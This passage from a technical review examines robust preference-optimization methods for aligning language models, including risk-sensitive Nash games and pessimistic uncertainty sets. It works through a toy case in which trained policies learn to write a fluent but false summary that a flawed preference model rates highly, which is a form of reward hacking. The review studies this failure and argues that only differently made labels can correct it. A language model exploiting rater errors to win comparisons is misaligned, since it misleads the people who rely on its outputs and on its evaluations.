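Horwitz and colleagues (May 2026) change the payoff instead of the preference function. Suppose one response has a 60 percent chance of beating each of the opponent's responses, while another is certain to beat 60 percent of them and lose to the rest. Both have an average win rate of 60 percent, so their payoffs are equal in the ordinary game. A *risk measure* can separate them by giving bad outcomes more weight. For example, the average win rate over the worst quarter of outcomes is 60 percent for the first response and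 zero for the second.

Unlike the pessimistic games, this one keeps self-play simple, because one policy can still play both sides. Horwitz and colleagues use risk measures that are translation invariant, meaning that adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the measure. They prove that this property leaves both players with the same equation to solve.

But the game takes P̂ as given. In the earlier example, P̂ ranks the exploit e first. Against an opponent that always writes e, each response has only one possible outcome, so the risk measure equals the average. Without a KL penalty, always writing e is therefore still an equilibrium.

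Horwitz and colleagues bound how far the equilibrium can move when the preferences change. Its log-probabilities change by at most the change in risk-adjusted win rates divided by a stability constant. In the ordinary game that constant is τ, so the protection comes from the KL penalty. A risk measure can make the constant larger or smaller. With τ = 0.008, the bound for the ordinary game still allows large shifts.

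Their framework can also apply a risk measure to groups of annotators, if the preference model estimates each group's preferences separately. This would help if one group noticed the invented facts and its objections were lost in the average, but not if every group missed them.

In experiments on data about helpful and harmful answers, a policy won a comparison only if a language model preferred its answer and a separate cost model rated it safer. On the worst eighth of 100 randomly chosen prompts, the best risk-sensitive policy won 37.1 percent of the time, compared with 27.1 percent for a similar policy trained on averages. That eighth is only 12 or 13 prompts, and the reported spread on each figure is about 10 points. Across five risk-sensitive policies and four kinds of prompts, the win rate on the worst quarter of prompts rose in 13 of 20 cases and fell in 7. The method may well reduce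 outcomes that these two models rate as bad, but that is different from resisting errors in their ratings.

### When the true preferences lie outside the set

The guarantees of the pessimistic games hold only if U contains P*, and none of the experiments shows how to ensure this. In their small games, Gupta and colleagues chose the smallest set that contained the true preferences, which they could do only because they knew those preferences. Ahmed and colleagues leave the choice of radius to experts or users, and suggest deriving it from the amount of data when sampling error is the only concern.

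In the example of the three summaries, P̂ gives e win rates of 55 and 60 percent over g and o, but the true rates are 5 and 10 percent. By Ahmed and colleagues' measure, P̂ is about 1.14 away from the true preferences, so the ball would need a radius nearly three times the largest used for training in their small games. A radius of 1.14 would also let the adversary choose a preference function in which e always beats both alternatives, since that function is only 1.11 away from P̂. Under it, a policy that never writes e would lose every comparison with e. A ball large enough to include the true preferences therefore forces the policy to write the exploit some of the time.

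A ball that is too small to contain P* can still help. At a radius of 0.2 and without a KL penalty, the robust policy writes e about 57 percent of the time instead of always. People would prefer its output to g in about 24 percent of comparisons, up from 5 percent. The policy is still bad, and its guaranteed worst-case win rate of about 35 percent does not hold for people because their preferences lie outside the ball.

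A set built from the labels does better when P̂ is wrong because labels are scarce, but it fails when the labels themselves are wrong. Suppose hurried labelers choose the smooth but false summary e over g 55 percent of the time and over o 60 percent of the time, while people who check the source would choose it 5 and 10 percent of the time. With 100 labels for each pair, an interval of two standard errors puts e's win rate over g between 45 and 65 percent. Under plain pessimism, the policy then writes e 75 percent of the time. With 10,000 labels for each pair, the interval shrinks to between 54 and 56 percent, and the policy always writes e. Restricting the opponent does not help, because the data now cover e thoroughly.

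No method that uses only the same labels could avoid this bias, because a population that really did prefer e 55 percent of the time would produce labels with exactly the same distribution as one that prefers g but labels in a hurry. Gupta and colleagues define the true preferences in their theorem as the ones that generated the labels, and the bound is correct for those. Collecting new comparisons during training would not correct the bias if the same people judged them under the same conditions. Correcting it would require labels made differently, for instance by people with the source text and enough time to read it.

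The evaluations leave a similar gap, because learned models judged the outputs in all three papers' language-model experiments. The instructions given to Gemini for judging the Reddit summaries favored very short ones, which suited P3O. The three judges in Robust Nash Alignment came from different developers, but they may all overrate fluent writing. The robust policies were also compared with Nash-MD rather than with μ. In a direct test, people would check summaries from P3O, Nash-EMA and μ against the original posts at several points in training, to see whether P3O still wins when length counts neither for nor against a summary.
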